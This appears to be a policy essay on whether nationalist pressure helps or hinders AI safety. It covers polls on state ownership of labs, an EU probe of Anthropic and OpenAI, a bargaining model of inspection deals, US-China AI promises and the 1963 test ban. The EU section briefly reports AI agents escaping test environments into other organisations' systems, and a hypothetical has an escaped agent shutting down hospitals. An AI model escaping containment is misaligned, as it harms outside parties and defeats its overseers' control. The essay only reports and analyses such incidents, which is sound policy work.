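The two Napolitan figures are the most comparable because the same 1,000 voters answered both questions. In Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025), 56 percent rejected government stakes in general, but only 38 percent opposed the Intel deal. Some of those who made an exception may have thought the country needs its own chip maker, a techno-nationalist reason. Others may have backed the deal because Trump had already made it. Even so, 43 percent of voters wanted the government to sell the shares as quickly as possible, while 32 percent wanted it to keep them.

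The second poll supports the idea that loyalty to Trump mattered. The Washington Times (2025) reports that 83 percent of Republicans favoured stakes in subsidised security firms, while 51 percent of Democrats opposed them. If economic populism were behind the 62 percent, Democrats should have been at least as keen, especially as Sanders also supported the idea. The question mentioned national security and taxpayers' money, so respondents could have said yes out of patriotism or because they wanted a return on the subsidy. The poll had only 600 respondents, so the party figures are rough.

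Verasight, by contrast, asked about American companies and a fund for the American public, without mentioning a foreign owner or rival. The 69 percent result is therefore mostly evidence of economic populism. The poll took place during a run of layoffs that companies blamed on AI while spending more on computing. The result probably overstates how firm the support is, because the question did not mention costs such as lower investment. To separate the motives, a pollster could ask about a profitable AI company with no government customers and a loss-making one that supplies the army. Populists should want a share of the profitable company, and nationalists a share of the army supplier.

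Trump's openness to government stakes wasn't simply a response to public demand either. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials well before Sanders published his bill, although Republican strategists were also watching AI become unpopular among Trump's supporters. Sacks, who had already used the rivalry with China to argue against regulation, now used it to argue against government ownership, objecting that nationalisation could end in a "CCP-style social credit system" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party).

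Public ownership could make labs less safe. A government that owns half of a lab earns more when the lab releases models quickly. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes this conflict as entangling the public interest with corporate profit. Public board members might counter that incentive if they cared more about safety than dividends. A golden share like the one the government holds in US Steel would avoid the conflict, since it gives a veto without a share of the profits. The Verasight respondents may want that kind of oversight as well as the money. TechRadar reports that 89 percent of them wanted companies to disclose all their internal safety tests.

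### The European Commission and American labs

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the month. Both companies are American, and European politicians had complained loudly since June about dependence on American labs. If the companies' nationality explained the plan, nationalism would have led to safety enforcement, at least against foreign companies.

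By mid-October, Euronews reported, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. The companies' conduct explains these questions better than nationalist pressure does. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, and the Commission was asking about those incidents. It had gained the power to act on the answers only weeks earlier. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those rules cover every company that offers such models in the EU, including European ones such as Mistral.

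Meta is also American and had disclosed an incident of its own, yet Bloomberg named only the other two. Its absence counts against a general campaign against American labs, but it also shows that disclosing an incident did not automatically lead to an investigation. The Commission may have judged Meta's case less serious or be leaving it for later. Testing whether foreign labs get stricter treatment would require a similar accident at a European lab.

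European feeling about American technology could still influence how far the Commission goes, for example whether it settles for promises or imposes a large fine. Its planned sovereignty rules for cloud services are a separate and more openly nationalist policy, which favours suppliers that foreign governments can't control. An AI Act case would depend on containment and testing, and the two companies may have a defence unrelated to their nationality. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts research, and that tests on unreleased models fall outside it. If they are right, the Commission could not act on such an escape from a European lab either.

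## Does nationalist pressure help or hinder safety agreements between governments?

Without an agreement between governments, a country that limits what its own labs may train has no assurance that a rival will do the same. Nationalist pressure would probably make it harder to reach any agreement that let foreign inspectors into labs. Despite such pressure, Washington and Beijing made several modest promises about AI in 2026, a year of new chip controls, travel bans and a spy scandal. But those promises required little of either side, so they are weak evidence that a stricter deal could last despite public anger.

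### Bargaining abroad and at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes national leaders as negotiating at two tables at once, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, party allies and interest groups. Two countries can reach a deal only if their "win-sets", the agreements each could get accepted at home, overlap. Acceptance may take a formal vote, such as the US Senate's on a treaty, or just the consent of people who would have to carry out the deal, such as company executives.

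Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its domestic oil price rise. Both promises met resistance at home, but each had supporters in the government that made it, and foreign pressure helped those supporters win the argument. An AI agreement could work the same way. Americans who want limits on training have to answer the objection that Chinese labs would ignore them, and an agreement that bound China too would weaken that objection.

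Suppose two countries are negotiating over inspections of each other's AI labs. On a scale from 0 to 100, 0 means no inspections and 100 means inspectors may see anything at any time. Country A's voters and legislature will accept up to 60, because anything more would expose its companies' secrets. Country B's voters and legislature will not accept less than 40, because they don't trust a promise they can't check. Any agreement from 40 to 60 would satisfy both countries, and if the leaders split the difference, they settle on 50.

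Then newspapers in A report that B's spies have stolen one of its best models, and public anger cuts A's limit to 30. B still needs 40, so no agreement is possible, even if both leaders privately want one. If A's leader signs at 40 anyway, the legislature rejects the deal. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, in which a leader breaks a promise he or she meant to keep. Woodrow Wilson negotiated the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and then could not get it through the Senate.

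Milder anger would help A's negotiator. If A's limit fell only to 45, the range would be 40 to 45 and the halfway point 42.5, which is closer to what A wants. The negotiator could truthfully tell B that voters at home would reject anything above 45. Weiss similarly argues that Chinese leaders who allow protests are more believable when they refuse to back down. But B can't observe A's real limit, and a negotiator who claims it is 35 when it is 45 may lose a deal that both countries would have accepted.

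Fear of accidents can widen the range again, because a country's win-set grows when its people expect to suffer more without an agreement. Suppose that, after the spy scandal, an AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down hospitals in both countries. Voters in A may now accept inspections up to 50, while B's voters, who are also frightened, may demand at least 45. That leaves a range of 45 to 50. If B's voters demanded 55, no deal would be possible. So after strong anger in A, an accident makes a deal possible only if it raises A's limit by at least 10 points more than it raises B's minimum.

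| Situation | Most that A accepts | Least that B accepts | Possible agreements | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60 | 40 | 40 to 60 | 50 |
| Mild anger in A | 45 | 40 | 40 to 45 | 42.5 |
| Strong anger in A | 30 | 40 | None | – |
| Strong anger in A, then an accident | 50 | 45 | 45 to 50 | 47.5 |
| The same, but the accident frightens B more | 50 | 55 | None | – |

*Invented figures on a scale of inspection from 0 to 100.*

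Under a mutual inspection agreement, each country is both inspector and inspected. Nationalist sentiment makes people want more inspection of the rival and less of their own labs. If it rises in both countries at once, each government demands more inspection of the other and accepts less at home, so the range of terms both would accept narrows.

### How nationalism could prevent an agreement

Foreign inspectors are an obvious target for nationalists because an inspector who can confirm that a lab tested its model properly may also learn how the lab trained it. Under the American deemed export rule, a Chinese inspector might need a licence to do the job at an American lab. A Chinese lab that showed its methods to Americans could be restricted by China's own rules on technical know-how.

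People may also see restraint as surrender. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a column published during the Beijing summit in May, describes the writer telling a Chinese counterpart that, even after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow took over ten years to cooperate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well" for Moscow. Many Americans remember arms control with Moscow as a success, but someone in Beijing may remember it as something the losing side agreed to before collapsing.

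American politicians warn that any safety rule would let China win. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that talk of "winning the AI race" dominates many policy discussions in Washington. Xiao warns that if the two governments discuss AI only as a rivalry, they may miss one of the few areas where they can still cooperate. Travel rules harm cooperation more slowly, because safety researchers who can't meet have little chance to agree on how to test a model or to learn whom to trust.

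### How nationalism could help

Governments that control their technology companies tightly can keep the promises they make on the companies' behalf. Beijing made Meta and Manus reverse a completed sale, and Washington got two Anthropic models taken offline within a few hours. Both governments have shown that they can make a company comply, as they would need to do if they agreed to hold back a dangerous kind of model.

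But a government's power over a lab doesn't assure a rival government that it will use that power. It may even increase suspicion, since foreigners will find it harder to believe that the lab acts independently. Washington's legal power is also less certain than Beijing's. The Anthropic letter relied on a doubtful reading of export law, and another lab might fight a similar order in court.

Leaders with a reputation for toughness can compromise with less political damage. Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, visited Mao's China in 1972, and a Democratic president who did the same would have faced accusations of weakness. Trump may have some of the same protection. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of his first administration, praised his efforts to make an AI deal with Beijing. This suggests that the range of deals his supporters would accept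 depends partly on who is negotiating, though the evidence is weak because the institute might praise any deal he made.

Nationalists can also support safety talks for their own country's benefit. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued the talks for insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade a hawkish senator, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to say less at the next meeting.

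### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, Trump and Xi made a deal in South Korea. The leading Chinese commitments concerned fentanyl ingredients, critical minerals and retaliation against American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

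At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that the two governments described the summit as a whole differently, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine, and called the ambiguity useful to both. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

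On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Within a week, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments confirmed that they would set up the system and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report.

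The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout, though it is otherwise almost identical. Each government could present the same agreement at home in its own wording, which is harmless when the difference is only a name. A disagreement over what the two sides were required to report would be more dangerous.

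Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, at their third meeting of the year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, and a drone that picks its own target might be barred under the first wording but allowed under the second.

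The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's proposal that the two countries guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Beijing may well have agreed to more than its state news agency reported, but so far the details come only from the American side.

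Nationalist pressure was strong that week. The US Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions three days earlier, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had abruptly resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections. Yet Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Bessent said the spying allegations did not come up.

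The leaders avoided a clash by treating safety and competition as separate issues. Bessent said that human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that American labs had to keep their lead. Trump can therefore tighten chip controls for voters who fear China and still sign a safety promise. This approach has limits because some safety measures directly affect competition. Slowing the training of new models, for example, would shrink a leading lab's advantage.

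*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This reason was techno-nationalist, but it came from the president. Most American voters, when they have to choose, put safety rules ahead of the lead. The alert system and the military promise also required no inspectors and did not limit what a lab may train. On the invented scale, these agreements are close to 0, where nationalists have little to object to.

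The promises still have some value. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts think working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, although the September summit produced no major breakthroughs. Bessent also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. That would go further than a hotline, because it would bring together people who know how the tests work. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, see such contact as a habit the two governments need to form before an emergency.

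### Safety institutes and allies

Cooperation among friendly countries has also faced nationalist pressure. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, the EU and several other governments launched a network of national AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. China was not a member. The institutes had already begun to compare methods and test models together.

The Trump administration changed the American approach to this work. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* records that the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that the international network dropped "safety" from its name in December. The American centre's new duties included assessing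 adversaries' AI and protecting American companies from foreign regulation. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that rated DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones.

The duties changed more than the name suggests. A body that tests a rival's models in order to warn customers away from them will find it harder to work with that rival on safety. But the network survived, and the new name may have helped to keep the United States in it, because an American official can defend joint work on measurement to colleagues who regard "safety" as a cover for regulation. No published evidence shows that the American public asked for these changes.

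China set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. Carnegie Endowment researchers see it as a sign that Chinese institutions had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for international coordination, even while the country pursued self-sufficiency in AI. A government can evidently seek independence from foreign technology and still want other governments to agree on the dangers of AI.

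The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was a harder test of relations with allies. It made no exception for governments that test models alongside the United States so, read literally, it barred British and Japanese testers from examining the models that American officials considered most dangerous.

French and British politicians mainly complained of dependence on American labs rather than calling for a safety agreement. Those complaints could help or hinder an agreement. An ally that fears another cut-off might want a treaty that guarantees access for its testers. It might also pay for its own frontier lab, which any future agreement would then have to cover. Europe had drawn up plans for sovereign cloud services before the letter, which suggests that independence was already the more popular answer.

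In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. As industry employees, the signers were probably better placed than most nationalists to know what the labs were building.

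The Trump and Xi agreements do not cover pacing. Still, the request for tools may be the part of the letter that works best when nationalist sentiment is strong. If a device could confirm how much computing a lab had used without revealing anything about its model, country A in the example could accept far more checking. Country B's voters would also have to trust the device, which is harder if engineers in A built it.

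### What Americans and Chinese think of an AI deal

Most Americans support an AI agreement with China when a pollster describes an attractive one. In a poll cited in America First Policy Institute's *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, 77 percent supported Trump making a deal with China to ensure that terrorists can't use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and 9 percent opposed it. The question describes a deal against terrorists, whom almost everyone dislikes, and mentions no drawbacks. Support would presumably fall if the deal also required letting Chinese inspectors into Californian labs.

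Other polls cover cooperation with China more generally. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) reports that most Americans favoured cooperation on diplomatic issues that affect both countries. The Committee of 100, a civic group, ran that survey in June 2025, soon after Trump announced his largest tariffs. In May 2026 the conservative think tank American Compass and the pollster YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans, who preferred a deal with China by 66 percent to 12. Even the group labelled "China Hawks" preferred one by 55 percent to 24. The question was about economics, so it shows only that people who distrust China may still want to bargain with it.

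Americans also doubt that China would honour an AI agreement. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found before mid-2024 that 74 percent did. The figure is old and the group is partisan, but the doubt is plausible. Voters who expect cheating will want inspections, and China would probably ask for the same access in return.

Fear of AI was widespread by the autumn of 2026 and could increase support for an agreement. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published days after the Washington summit, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at the university, said they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Fear of such misuse supports a joint effort against terrorists, but it can equally support keeping AI away from China if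 voters see Chinese hackers as the people most likely to do the harm.

Goddard also reports that Trump's voters care especially about staying ahead of China. Their reaction matters most to him, but they are also the most likely to accept a deal because he made it. A poll could separate these effects by describing the same agreement to everyone and telling half the respondents that Trump had negotiated it.

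Nobody seems to have surveyed the Chinese public about an AI agreement with the United States. The nearest evidence is a survey that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center ran between April and June 2025. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that only 17 percent saw the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to mix cooperation with containment. Respondents in the *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, supported economic cooperation even though they thought Washington was trying to contain China.

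China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* reports that, among Chinese survey respondents who considered the United States a national security threat, 80 percent saw its economic influence as a threat and only 31 percent its political values. The report links the economic concern to the struggle over chips and supply chains. An AI agreement that left American chip controls in place might therefore seem one-sided to many Chinese citizens, although the alert system and the military promise both did so without visible protest.

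Chinese respondents may have repeated the official position, which in 2025 already combined rivalry with openness to talks. The surveys suggest that Xi would have little trouble presenting a limited AI agreement at home. They can't show how much freedom he would have after, for example, a crisis over Taiwan, when anger that officials had encouraged might be hard to calm.

### The test ban of 1963

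The United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute over inspections much like the one in the invented example, and American pollsters recorded what the public thought of the result. By early 1963 the two countries and Britain had spent years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments of the time could not always tell underground explosions from earthquakes, so American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered two or three and suspected that inspectors would be spies. President Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept so few, so the two win-sets did not overlap.

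The negotiators solved the problem by narrowing the agreement. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's borders, so neither had to admit inspectors. Trump and Xi's 2026 promises also avoided inspections, but they have yet to stop a known programme, whereas the 1963 treaty ended tests that both superpowers had been conducting.

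Fear had helped create the demand for a test ban. Fallout from an American test in 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found fallout in milk and in children's teeth. The missile crisis of October 1962 then brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. They agreed on a hotline in June 1963, two months before they signed the test ban. So governments can set up a channel for handling incidents before they reach a more serious agreement, although the missile crisis probably did more than the hotline to bring about the treaty.

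Public support grew as politicians campaigned for the treaty. Harris polls found that unqualified approval rose from about half of Americans in July to about four in five in September, when the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Between the two polls, Kennedy spoke on television about the danger of fallout to children, and a citizens' committee that the White House had encouraged ran advertisements. The timing suggests that leaders' cues turned favourable public opinion into overwhelming support. Kennedy also reassured hawks by promising the Joint Chiefs of Staff an active programme of underground tests. He won support for limiting one kind of weapons test by expanding another, much as Amodei pairs a limit on training with stricter chip controls.

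The comparison with the nuclear test ban fails first because dangerous AI training is harder to detect than a nuclear test in the atmosphere. Such a test leaves fallout that aircraft can sample from a distance. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. An agreement on training would therefore need something like the on-site inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on in 1963.

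Governments owned all the nuclear weapons, and few businesses lost anything when tests moved underground, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI and earn money from every new model. Nuclear fallout harmed people on all sides, and the danger was easy to explain to a parent. Many people fear AI, but they disagree about whether the danger lies in the technology, in criminals or in the rival country, and each view calls for a different agreement.

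China, the country that matters most to AI agreements today, refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty and denounced it as a fraud by powers that wanted to keep their nuclear monopoly. Its first nuclear test, in October 1964, was in the atmosphere. Chinese leaders saw that safety agreement as a way to hold China back, and their successors may see a limit on AI training the same way as long as American labs are ahead.
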